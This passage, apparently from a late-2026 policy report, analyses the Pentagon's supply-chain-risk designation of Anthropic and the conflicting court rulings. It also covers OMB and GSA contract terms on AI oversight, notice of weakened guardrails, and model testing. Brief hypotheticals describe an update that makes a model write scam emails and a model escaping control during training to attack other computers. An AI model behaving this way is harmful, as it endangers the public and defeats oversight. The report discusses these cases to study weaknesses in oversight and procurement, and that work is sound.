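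Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next afternoon, President Trump used social media to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, except that the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and added that no military contractor, supplier or partner could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this barred a company that sewed uniforms for the Army from using Claude to do its accounts. The government's lawyers later conceded that Hegseth had no statutory authority for the ban on commercial activity.

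Within hours, GSA suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its shared AI service, and the Treasury, the State Department and other civilian agencies cut off access. Agencies had been ordered to stop using Anthropic's models, so its OneGov agreement was almost useless. Judge Lin blocked the ban with a preliminary injunction on March 26, and the current OneGov discount followed in October.

The Pentagon's formal paperwork came after its announcement. Michael completed a four-page risk memorandum on Monday, March 2, one business day after Hegseth's post. Hegseth signed the designation on March 3, and Anthropic received notice on March 4. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

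### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth sent two designation letters, each under a different statute. Both statutes let officials keep a risky supplier out of government systems, and both require a written finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

Congress enacted the first, 10 U.S.C. 3252, in the defense authorization act for 2011 because it worried that suppliers in a global technology industry might slip counterfeit parts or malicious code into military systems. The law applies only to national security systems. The Secretary must consult procurement officials and explain to Congress which milder measures he considered and why they would not work.

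The other statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and agency heads across the government can use it. The agency must normally give the supplier notice and a chance to respond before it acts, but it can postpone both for an urgent national security reason. Challenges under this law go directly to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit, and other courts cannot hear them.

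| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Acts covered | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or to "otherwise subvert" a system | The same first two, extracting data, or to "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Notice to the supplier beforehand | Not in the statute, though the Constitution may require it | Required unless urgent |
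| Court that heard Anthropic's challenge | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Result | Unlawful | Upheld, 2-1 |

Anthropic sued in both courts on March 9. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* explains that the Washington case was not an appeal from the California one. The D.C. Circuit could therefore rule against Anthropic without reversing Lin, and Lin's judgment did not remove the designation that the D.C. Circuit was reviewing.

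### The California ruling

On August 27, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims without a trial. She held that Hegseth had misread section 3252, skipped required steps, punished the company for its speech and denied it a fair hearing.

Lin concluded that Congress had aimed the statute at covert acts, and that a supplier who openly insists on a contract term is not a saboteur. The government also narrowed its argument during the case. Michael first claimed that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it can't access a model once the Pentagon has deployed it, can't see the department's prompts, and can change the model only by supplying a new one, which the department tests first. The government did not contest this, and argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin answered that many technology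 suppliers could do the same with an update.

She also found gaps in the procedure. Neither the record nor Hegseth's letters to Congress discussed milder measures. Regulations called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the department relied on Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

For its retaliation claim, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still avoid liability by proving that it would have done the same without the speech. Lin found direct evidence of motive in Michael's memorandum, which listed Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons the risk the company posed had grown. Hegseth's post had also accused the company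 of "arrogance". The timing was consistent with retaliation too, since the ban came one day after Amodei's public refusal.

The government replied that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without consequences, and that officials acted only when it rejected the contract term. Lin was not persuaded, because the same two limits had been in force for about two years and nobody in the department had recorded a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public. She thought the "very close" email and the government's later talks with Anthropic about its Mythos model were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage.

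Lin held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government labeled it a security risk and shut it out of federal work. The company learned the factual basis for the designation only after it sued. If officials had asked, Anthropic could have corrected their mistake about its access to deployed models.

But Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the President had exceeded his constitutional powers, and she stressed that the Pentagon remains free to choose another supplier.

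### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

A month later, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the other designation in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas thought the Pentagon had "ample support" for reasonably doubting that Claude would do what the department needed. Anthropic admits that it builds restrictions into Claude, and those restrictions had more than once stopped the model from doing tasks that government users requested. There had also been a dispute over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation overseas.

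This reasoning depends on a broad reading of "otherwise manipulate". Anthropic argued that the phrase should cover only hostile acts because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, the majority took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", which makes the supplier's motive irrelevant. Almost any developer controls its model in that sense, because training shapes what the model will and won't do.

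Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm's largely critical analysis, describes how the majority dealt with the other arguments. In this case too, the government had abandoned its claim about deployed models, but the court found it enough that Anthropic trained Claude and could supply updates. The court excused the lack of advance notice because the matter was urgent, noting that the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. Anthropic had also responded afterwards without changing Hegseth's mind.

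On free speech, the majority agreed that Anthropic had spoken on a protected subject and had suffered harm, but it found "no causal connection" between the speech and the harm. In its view, Hegseth excluded the company because it refused a term that he considered essential.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic fits the statute's definition of a supply-chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that she argued the company "did fall" within it. This is almost certainly a slip for "did not", since the majority upheld the designation on the ground that the company met the definition. On her reading, the exclusion would fail on the definition alone, regardless of how the speech and notice issues were decided.

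### Why the judges disagreed

The statutes' wording explains part of the split. "Any person" plainly covers an American company with no hostile intent, while "an adversary" covers it less clearly, and "manipulate" is milder than "subvert". The D.C. Circuit relied on these differences to distinguish Lin's ruling, and one could reasonably accept each court's interpretation of the statute before it.

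The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin reviewed a government-wide ban, a boycott that covered contractors' private business, and a designation. A court that sees all three together will more readily conclude that officials meant them as punishment. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the Pentagon's decision about its own supply chain, which looks more like a customer's choice.

But the courts do disagree about motive, and statutory wording can't resolve that. Each court's account leaves one fact hard to explain. Hegseth threatened the designation on February 24 if Anthropic refused a contract term, and he carried out the threat when it refused, which supports the majority's account. But if the refusal was the only reason, it's hard to see why Michael wrote so much in his memorandum about what the company had told the press.

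The judges also weighed the military's uncertainty differently. Lin treated the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control as a minor problem with the wrong version of the product. She described the operational dispute as little more than one Anthropic executive's comment to a software vendor, after which Amodei confirmed that the company had no objection. Katsas thought such incidents were enough to leave the department unsure of a tool it might need in combat. This evidence is thin if the legal question is whether Anthropic was likely to sabotage the military, but considerably stronger if the question is whether the military could count on Claude for every lawful task.

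### What is in force

The Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under section 4713 remains in force. The D.C. Circuit refused on April 8 to suspend it while the case was pending, and denied Anthropic's challenge in September. Appeals courts often withhold the formal mandate that ends a case while a rehearing request is pending. Doing so here would not help Anthropic, because the exclusion was never stayed and was already in effect when the court ruled.

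The exclusion is narrower than the one in Hegseth's post. The court explained in its April order, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), that contractors may not use Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work but may still use Claude for other customers. Whether a contractor may also run its payroll with Claude is less clear. The contractor may have to examine its contract, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects the answer to vary from case to case.

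The section 3252 designation, by contrast, has no effect, because Lin's court has permanently enjoined it. National Law Review reports no further action in that case. The government had appealed her preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, where both sides agreed to wait for the Washington ruling, but her final judgment has since superseded that injunction.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 |
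|---|---|
| Presidential ban on Anthropic at federal agencies | Lin held it unlawful retaliation and granted relief against the agencies that carried it out |
| Hegseth's bar on contractors' private dealings with Anthropic | Unlawful, and the government no longer defends it |
| Designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Permanently enjoined |
| Exclusion under 41 U.S.C. 4713 | In force for Pentagon work |

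On October 13, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, either before the same panel or the full court. It argued that the majority had taken a law about hostile foreign actors and applied it to potentially every government contractor. The administration opposed the request on November 18, contending that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Full-court rehearings are rare, though the dissent and the conflict with Lin's findings improve the odds somewhat. The losing side could still ask the Supreme Court to review the case.

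The Pentagon shows no sign of relenting. On November 20, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a risk. He complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Those restrictions are broader than the two limits in the court record, so he was either speaking loosely or describing Anthropic's standard terms rather than its last offer.

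### The case for each side

The argument for letting the government use a model for any lawful purpose begins with accountability. Voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can replace the head of a private company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, argued in its D.C. Circuit brief that decisions about war must stay with officials who answer to the President and the public. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* says that a supplier that can withhold or set conditions on a critical technology creates a risk even if it means no harm.

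Another argument for an any-lawful-use term is that it gives everyone the same rule, which military lawyers already know how to apply. If each of the eight companies on the Pentagon's classified networks set its own limits, an officer who switched between models would have to remember which tasks each one allowed, and a plan that depended on several models would have to follow the strictest policy.

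Anthropic accepts much of this. Amodei wrote in February that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", and he offered several times to help it move to another supplier. Accountability gives the government a strong reason to insist on its term and to stop buying from a company that refuses, but a weaker reason to exclude that company from other contractors' work. A use can also be lawful without being democratically approved. If Congress has never considered what AI can extract from purchased location data, the analysis may be lawful only because nobody has voted on it.

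A supplier's best argument for refusing a use is that its model may not be reliable enough for it. Anthropic trains Claude and studies how it fails, and Amodei told Michael in January that the proposed limits came from this knowledge, not from doubts about the military's competence. An aircraft manufacturer that won't certify a plane above a certain weight makes the same kind of judgment, and few people would call that a veto over the Air Force. The two limits were also purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or monitor for violations, so its supposed veto was only a right to complain of a breach if it learned of one.

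Suppliers can also point to the consequences of treating a company as a security risk because it refused a term. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics firm would count as one for refusing to send staff into a war zone without adequate protection. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment without any findings or process. If companies decide they can't safely refuse a term, some will avoid defense work and others will stop raising concerns about their own products, and the Pentagon would then know less about the models it buys.

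The reliability argument has limits. The Pentagon tests each Claude model itself before using it, and could reasonably claim to be the better judge of whether a system is fit for combat. A company could also present almost any policy preference as a safety concern. And reliability does little to justify Anthropic's surveillance limit, because surveillance of millions of people becomes more objectionable as the model gets better at it.

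The two limits may therefore need different solutions. A contract could bar autonomous targeting until a model passes a test that both sides have agreed on, which would address the company's concern without giving the company an indefinite say. No test would settle whether the government should map the movements of millions of Americans. Until Congress settles that question, the answer will depend on the wording of the contract between the agency and the developer.

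## Writing safety and oversight terms into a contract

A contract for a frontier model must also specify who checks the model, who supervises its work and what the supplier must report when something changes. OMB leaves most of the checking to the agency and requires neutrality terms for LLMs. GSA adds its own clause to the contracts it signs. That clause includes a duty that directly concerns the model's safeguards, but the company that must carry it out often did not build the model.

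### What OMB requires of the agency

In April 2025 Vought issued M-25-21, a companion to his memorandum on buying AI. M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and sets seven minimum practices for high-impact uses, such as ranking disability claims.

| Practice | What the agency does | What it may need from the supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | Tests the system in conditions close to real use and plans for the risks | Access to the model, or results on the agency's test data |
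| Impact assessment | Records the purpose, expected benefits, data quality and likely effects | Information about the model's data and capabilities |
| Ongoing monitoring | Watches for falling performance and harmful effects | Notice of changes to the model |
| Staff training | Teaches operators to interpret the output and its limits | Documentation |
| Human oversight | Keeps a person able to intervene, with a fail-safe where practicable | Controls that let staff stop or override the system |
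| Remedies | Gives affected people a way to contest a decision | A record of what the system did |
| Feedback | Consults users and the public | Usually nothing |

An agency that buys a commercial model can't do much of this without the supplier's help. Under M-25-21, an agency that can't see the model or its data may test the service by querying it. But the results hold only for the version tested, so the contract has to require the supplier to report changes.

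Agencies had a year to adopt the practices and must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet them. AI in national security systems is exempt, as are small pilots that meet certain conditions. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a practice after finding in writing that following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

Most chatbots are outside the rules because they are used for tasks such as drafting emails and summarizing reports, which are not high-impact uses, however capable the model is. If a benefits officer starts asking the same chatbot which claims to reject, the use becomes high-impact, and no one at headquarters may know.

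### Neutrality terms for language models

Executive Order 14319, Trump's July 2025 order on LLMs, defines the two Unbiased AI Principles. Truth-seeking means a model should answer factual questions accurately and indicate uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete. Ideological neutrality means developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

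Contracts must require compliance with both principles. They must also make the vendor pay to take the model out of service if the agency terminates because the vendor broke the contract and failed to fix the problem within a reasonable time. Trump left OMB to make exceptions for national security systems, and its December 2025 memorandum, M-26-04, does not require these terms for those systems.

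Under M-26-04, agencies must at least obtain the developer's acceptable use policy, a model card or similar document, guidance for users, and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. A model card summarizes how the developer built and tested a model, and frontier developers often include tests for dangerous capabilities. An agency may therefore get safety information through a rule about political slant, but the rule does not require the agency to act on it.

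A DOE acquisition letter instructs the department's contracting officers to apply the neutrality rule. The letter makes compliance material to award and payment, meaning that DOE relies on it when choosing a supplier and when paying. A company that falsely claims to comply may face liability under the False Claims Act as well as an ordinary contract dispute. Neither OMB memorandum gives a model's safeguards against misuse the same status.

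GSA's final clause, by contrast, has no equivalent of the neutrality principle, though its accuracy duty repeats the truth-seeking principle almost word for word. Tillipman, whose reaction to the change gave FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’* its title, thought the original requirement was unworkable both technically and contractually, but noted that the executive order limits how far GSA can go. The order still binds agencies, so an agency that buys through GSA may have to add stricter wording itself. Contractors must also provide, on request, documentation and testing methods tied to the "unbiased AI principles", even though GSA has cut the list of principles from the clause.

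### How GSA's clause changed

GSA published an informal draft clause for its Schedule contracts on March 6, 2026, and a revised draft for formal comment on June 17. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) notes that GSA changed the clause's title from "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems" to "Basic Safeguarding of Data within Large Language Model Artificial Intelligence Systems". The new title is clumsy but more accurate, because most of the clause is about data.

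The March draft was very broad. It applied to contracts for "AI capabilities", a term GSA did not explain, and prohibited AI components from outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026). It would also have given contractors 30 days to disclose the AI systems they used, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026).

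TechNet (2026), a technology trade group, objected that the draft overrode suppliers' commercial terms. The Schedule exists to let agencies buy what companies already sell to other customers, and TechNet thought many providers could not run a separate version of their business for the government.

In June GSA divided the supply chain into four roles (developer, operator, integrator and service provider), each with its own companion clause (Holland & Knight, 2026). BSA, which represents software companies, replied that most of the requirements concerned measures that only the original developer controls. Companies that build products on other firms' models shared this concern, saying they could not guarantee a model's neutrality or make its developer disclose the steps behind an answer, according to the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause,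 GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026).

Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, reported that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and others feared the clause might exclude open-source AI. PSC (2026), a contractors' association, called the flowdown duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download. Such a developer may not know that a federal contractor is using its model, and usually has no subcontract that could include the terms.

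| Subject | March draft | June draft | Main objection or problem | September clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All "AI capabilities" | Any LLM that processes government data, with some exceptions | Could cover contractors' own tools | LLM must be a material feature and handle government data directly |
| Foreign AI | Non-U.S. components banned | Preference for U.S. systems | Might exclude open models | Preference stays, with relief for fully open models |
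| Supply chain | Contractor responsible for its AI providers | Four roles, each with a companion clause | Duties fell on firms that don't control the model | Flowdown depends on who handles government data |
| Commercial terms | Clause overrides them | Clause overrides them | Conflicts with commercial buying | Clause still overrides them |
| Security incidents | Report within 72 hours | Report within 72 hours, even for some incidents with no effect on government data | Too many reports | Report within 72 hours if government data may be affected |
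| Neutrality | Detailed principles | Detailed principles | Suppliers can't guarantee it | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity |
| Suspension | For noncompliance | Until the supplier fixes performance issues | | At any time |
| Decommissioning | Contractor pays reasonable costs | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Open-ended liability | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

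GSA gave industry much of what it wanted on scope, ownership and neutrality, but kept the rule that the clause prevails over a supplier's commercial agreements. GSA also strengthened its right to suspend a model. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, called the revised clause a significant improvement. The Alliance for Digital Innovation, which represents technology companies, still thought parts of the clause could keep suppliers out of the federal market.

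GSA does not expect to publish a line-by-line comparison of the old and new rules. In his memorandum, Koses encourages readers to make one with AI tools.

### Which purchases it covers

The clause applies only if an LLM is a "material feature" of the system the government is buying and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it.

The clause plainly covers a document assistant that summarizes case files and drafts replies. FedScoop reports that the clause now expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools. It probably does not cover a payroll system with a small chatbot on its help page, because the LLM is incidental to what the agency is buying. It also does not cover a consulting firm's use of ChatGPT to organize its own notes, as long as the government neither receives nor uses that tool.

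If one of these exclusions applies, the clause "self-deletes", so it has no effect even if it appears in the contract, unless the contracting officer specifies otherwise. This discretion matters for the consultants' notes, which might contain sensitive government material even though the agency never uses the software. Other contract terms on safeguarding information still apply to the notes, according to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026).

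The clause took effect on October 19 for new solicitations, but civilian agencies get most frontier models through existing Schedule contracts. GSA plans to add the clause to the Schedule in a revision called Refresh 34, according to Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026), and will change existing contracts through mass modifications, which apply one amendment to many contracts. OpenAI's current OneGov pricing began on October 1, before the clause took effect, so ChatGPT orders will come under the clause only after such a modification, unless GSA added it to the underlying contract early.

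### Data and the supply chain

Beyond the ban on training with government data, suppliers may not sell or license the data or use it for unrelated commercial purposes. They must keep it logically separate from other customers' data. When the contract ends, they must support its export in open or standard machine-readable formats. They must then permanently delete the data, along with backups, indexes and any model weights fine-tuned for the government.

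One GSA contract term protects "government usage context", which is what a supplier can learn from watching the government work. For example, logs might show that a trade office asked 900 questions about one steel company in a week. The logs may contain no government document, but a reader could guess that an investigation was under way. An article in Lawfare pointed out that the June draft did not define "government usage context". The final clause covers information that exists because the government used AI and that reveals how the government works or supports a material inference about its nonpublic activities. This protection is more important because GSA excluded logs and metadata from its definition of model outputs.

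The contractor must use "best efforts" to conduct due diligence on its AI subcontractors. It can rely on their written assurances and on existing material such as FedRAMP documents or audits instead of inspecting anything itself. It must then pass on the applicable terms to any subcontractor that handles government data and designs, develops, deploys, operates or monitors the AI, as NIST's voluntary risk framework describes those tasks.

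Nvidia had argued for this approach during the summer, when its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship." That makes sense for rules about storage and deletion, since a developer that never sees the data can't leak it. It works less well for rules about the model's behavior, because the company that trained the model knows first, and often best, when the model's safeguards have weakened, even if no government data passes through the company's servers.

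Contractors must also favor systems that are developed and operated in the United States and protected from foreign government control. After due diligence, they must disclose whether anyone modified or configured the model at a foreign government's request or to meet its requirements, according to MeriTalk. The term seems aimed at models that a foreign state has ordered to avoid certain subjects, but read literally, it would also cover an American developer that changed its model to comply with European AI law. The contractor only has to disclose the change, and the agency decides whether it matters.

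Fully open models, whose developers publish the architecture, weights, code and training data, are exempt from flowdown of the terms on foreign origin and control, but open-weight models are not. This distinction is reasonable because an agency can inspect a fully open model much more thoroughly, though few leading models qualify.

### Human oversight, records and suspension

GSA's clause requires suppliers to provide "commercially reasonable" means of oversight, which support the human oversight that M-25-21 requires of agencies for high-impact uses. Suppliers must provide them even for an ordinary chatbot, although M-25-21 does not require anyone at the agency to use them in that case.

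Many systems now take several steps before they answer, which may include writing out intermediate reasoning, looking up documents or acting as agents, for instance by editing a file. The supplier must provide a summary of the recorded steps in the user interface, if there is one, and through a documented software connection that includes an audit trail for administrators.

The duty is to summarize what the system records, not to explain the model's internal reasoning. Integrators can summarize a log without knowing how the model works, which meets part of their objection. But the summary depends on what the designer has the system record. An investigator can find out that an agent deleted a file if the system recorded the deletion, but there would be little to summarize if it recorded only the final answer, unless the agency had used the traceability term to ask for more.

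The clause lets the government run automated tests on models for bias, ideological content, truthfulness, safety and any other factor it chooses. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but worries that officials could call any content they dislike "ideological". That breadth is also useful for safety, because "safety" and "other factors" are wide enough to include tests for dangerous capabilities. But the clause doesn't require an agency to test, and an agency without the staff or expertise probably never will.

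The right to suspend use is the strongest tool in the clause. Under the June draft, a suspension lasted until the supplier had satisfactorily addressed performance issues. Now the government can suspend use at any time. When an agency pays for tokens, suspension also cuts the supplier's revenue immediately. But it only stops that agency from using the model, and the developer can keep selling the same version to everyone else.

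### When the supplier must give notice

The clause has five notice duties, and their deadlines run from different events.

| Event | Deadline | When the clock starts |
|---|---|---|
| A material change, such as adding or replacing an LLM | 30 calendar days before the change | Counted back from the change |
| The model's provider withdraws a version | 5 business days | The provider's notice |
| A material change that weakens guardrails or behavioral constraints, increases bias, or degrades performance or truthfulness | 7 calendar days | Unclear |
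| A material violation of the clause | 72 hours | The contractor's actual knowledge |
| A security incident that may affect government data | As soon as possible, at most 72 hours | Discovery |

After a security incident, the contractor must also preserve records for 90 days and send daily updates until it resolves the incident. For a system with FedRAMP authorization, a report the supplier already makes to another federal body can count if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

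The seven-day duty to report weaker guardrails is less precise than the security duties. The wording that FedScoop reports does not make clear whether the period runs from the change itself or from the day the contractor learns of it. The two dates are nearly the same for a developer that sells directly to the government, but they could be weeks apart for a company using another firm's model.

The wording also has two thresholds. There must be a "material change", and it must "materially" worsen the model. The Association for Competitive Technology (2026) had asked GSA to judge material changes by their risk. That is sensible, because developers adjust their products constantly and an agency would soon stop reading notices about trivial updates. But small changes add up, and a supplier that assessed each update separately might never send a notice. For example, if a model refuses 98% of dangerous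 requests and four updates each lower that rate by two percentage points, it will then refuse 90% and answer five times as many dangerous requests as before.

The 72-hour duties don't fill this gap. Under the clause, tricking a model into explaining how to build a weapon is a security incident only if it may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data. The deadline for violations starts only when the contractor has actual knowledge of one, so it may never start for a contractor that does not monitor the model.

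### Sorting the provisions

| Kind of condition | Provisions |
|---|---|
| Data and security | Limits on training, selling, storage and access; separation, export and deletion; usage context; subcontractor due diligence and flowdown; incident reports; preference for U.S. systems; foreign-modification disclosure |
| Permitted use | The government's license to use the model |
| Neutrality | "Reasonable efforts" on accuracy and objectivity; documentation on the unbiased AI principles; assessments for bias, truthfulness and ideological content |
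| Model safety | Notice of weaker guardrails; assessments for safety; human oversight, intervention and traceability; the record of intermediate steps |
| Depends on the reason | Suspension; notice of violations; notice of a new or replacement model |
| None of the four | Ownership of the model and custom work; precedence over commercial terms; notice of a version's withdrawal; the cap on decommissioning costs |

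Some of these placements are debatable. Foreign-modification disclosure is mainly about who controls the supply chain, but it could also reveal a change in the model's behavior. The 30-day notice of a replacement model resembles ordinary customer service, but it may do more for safety than the seven-day notice because it gives an agency time to test the new model before staff depend on it. The March draft would also have required simultaneous access to the old and new models, so an agency could have compared them.

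Oversight and step records count as model safety here because they help people notice and stop harmful behavior. The terms requiring them cover only the agency's own use. The only other model-safety conditions are a duty to report weaker safeguards and a right to run tests.

### What the clause leaves out

Legal 500, MeriTalk and FedScoop have each described the clause's duties in some detail. None mentions a requirement for dangerous-capability testing, a published safety framework, reports of incidents during training, or protection of the developer's own model weights. GSA's definitions of the other duties also suggest that the clause does not cover these subjects.

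Testing for dangerous capabilities means checking whether a model could, for example, help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The government could run such tests under its right to assess the model, but the developer appears to have no duty to run them or to share results it already has. Specialist evaluators, such as Commerce's testing center, are better placed to do this work than most agencies.

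A safety framework is a document that explains which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The documentation that contractors must provide on request is tied to the unbiased AI principles, so a developer could apparently meet that requirement fully without having a safety framework.

The reporting duty covers an LLM "used in the performance of the contract", so it does not apply to incidents during training. If a developer lost control of a model during training and the model attacked another company's computers, no agency's data would be involved. The developer would not have to report the incident to GSA under this clause, even if it planned to sell the finished model to the government a month later.

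Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model without its developer's safeguards. The duty to delete weights fine-tuned for the government protects the government's information but does little to prevent theft of the original model. FedRAMP may offer some protection for a copy running on an authorized service, but other copies on the developer's research systems could fall outside that review. The theft of one of those copies would not necessarily trigger a report.

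GSA has a fair reason for leaving these matters out of a standard clause. Most of its contractors did not train the model they sell, and a reseller can't promise to guard weights it has never held. But a clause could put these duties on the developer alone. GSA's June draft did this for other duties in a companion clause for developers.

### A worked example

An agency places a $2 million order for a document assistant made by a small software vendor. The assistant runs on a frontier developer's LLM and sends it the agency's documents through the developer's online service. The clause applies because the LLM is a material feature and government data goes straight into it. The developer handles that data, so the vendor must pass on the applicable terms to the developer.

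On Monday, March 1, 2027, the developer updates the model to reduce unnecessary refusals. The update works, but the model now also writes convincing scam emails in the agency's name when asked. The developer's tests had shown this before release.

| Date | What happens | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | The update goes live, and only the developer knows its effect | The developer should tell the vendor, if their agreement requires it |
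| March 3 | The vendor reads the developer's notice | The vendor decides whether the change is material |
| March 8 | Seven days have passed since the update | Notice to the contracting officer is due, on the stricter reading |
| March 10 | Seven days have passed since the vendor learned of it | Notice is due, on the looser reading |

The contracting officer may know little about AI, so he or she must forward the notice to the staff who run the assistant. Those staff can then test the assistant, restrict who uses it or suspend it. If the agency has no procedure for handling the notice, the vendor can meet its deadline while employees go on using the weakened model.

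Now suppose the developer says nothing, and the vendor learns of the update from a user on March 22. On the stricter reading, its notice is already two weeks late. If that is a material violation, the vendor must report it within 72 hours of realizing this, by about March 25. If the update counts as replacing the model, the vendor should have given notice by January 30, before it could have known about the change.

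The arrangement is even weaker if the vendor runs the model through a cloud company and the developer never handles the agency's data. The flowdown then applies to the cloud company, which may know nothing about the refusals, but not to the developer, which knows about them. The vendor needs its own agreement with the developer, requiring prompt notice of any update that weakens safeguards. A vendor that is a small customer of the developer may struggle to get one, so the agency should ask before award whether the vendor has it.

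If the vendor can restore the refusals, perhaps by adding its own filter, the agency can resume use and nobody pays for decommissioning. If the vendor fails to fix the problem and the agency terminates the order for cause, the vendor is liable for decommissioning costs only up to 25% of the order, or $500,000.

| Actual decommissioning cost | Vendor pays | Agency pays |
|---|---|---|
| $350,000 | $350,000 | $0 |
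| $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| $800,000 | $500,000 | $300,000 |

The result depends on what counts as a decommissioning cost. Exporting documents and removing the software surely count. Retraining employees is less certain to count, and it could be the largest cost. If 2,000 employees each spent four hours retraining at $60 an hour, that alone would cost $480,000, nearly the whole cap.

The developer that weakened the model owes the agency nothing under this term unless it is the contractor. The vendor could try to recover the money from the developer only if their own agreement allows it.

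Tying the cap to the size of the order also makes it negligible for the introductory offers. Google currently charges $0.47 per agency. If GSA added the clause to an order at that price, Google's maximum liability for decommissioning would be about 12 cents.

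## Testing models before agencies rely on them

GSA's clause gives an agency the right to assess a model, but the agency still needs someone to test it. Agencies can try models themselves on a platform GSA runs. Commerce's testing center examines frontier models before and after release, and since June 2026 the NSA has led a separate, classified process. Developers take part in both programs voluntarily, and the public now sees almost none of the results.

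### Three questions a test can answer

An agency that wants a model to summarize benefit appeals first needs to know whether the model can do the task. Its staff could give the model 200 closed appeals and compare its summaries with those that employees wrote at the time. The agency is best placed to run this test because it has the files and knows what a good summary looks like. If the model's output will largely decide the appeals, OMB's rules on high-impact uses require a test of this kind.

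The agency also needs to know whether the model behaves as the contract says, including whether an employee can stop it halfway through a task, whether the log records which documents the model opened, and whether the model still refuses the requests it refused when the agency signed the contract. Agency staff or the contractor can run these checks, but they have to repeat them whenever the developer updates the model.

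Finally, someone should test the model for dangerous capabilities. Few agencies can do this, so the work falls to developers and to specialists at Commerce and the NSA.

| Question | Who usually tests | What the result covers |
|---|---|---|
| Does it do the agency's task? | The agency | One use, with the agency's own data |
| Does it behave as the contract says? | The agency or the contractor | The version and settings under contract |
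| Does it have dangerous capabilities? | The developer, Commerce's center, the NSA | The model itself, whoever uses it |

A good result on one question is little evidence about the others. A model could summarize all 200 appeals perfectly and also be excellent at hacking, and the summaries would not reveal it. A dangerous capability is not always a reason to reject a model, because an agency that defends networks may want the model that is best at hacking.

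### What an agency can learn on USAi

USAi is GSA's central platform for agencies to test and adopt AI. It has offered models from several companies, so an agency can presumably compare them on its own work before buying one. This mostly answers the first question but only partly answers the second, because the version an agency later buys through a reseller may have different settings.

In March 2026 GSA signed a memorandum of understanding with Commerce's center, then called CAISI, which agreed to support USAi's evaluation needs. Tillipman (2026), in *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, cites the memorandum as evidence that the government is beginning to rely formally on centralized evaluation. Centralizing the work makes sense because otherwise every agency would have to find its own experts. But supporting a platform's evaluations doesn't mean deciding which models may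 appear on it, so an agency shouldn't treat a model's presence on USAi as proof that CAISI tested it for dangerous capabilities. A model may also be absent for reasons unrelated to testing, as when GSA removed Anthropic's models in February because of the President's ban.

If an agency keeps its test files and records the exact model version and settings it used in a trial, staff can run the same 200 appeals through any replacement model during the 30 days' notice that GSA's clause requires.

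### Commerce's testing center

The center signed its first testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The center added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and said it had renegotiated the two older agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities.

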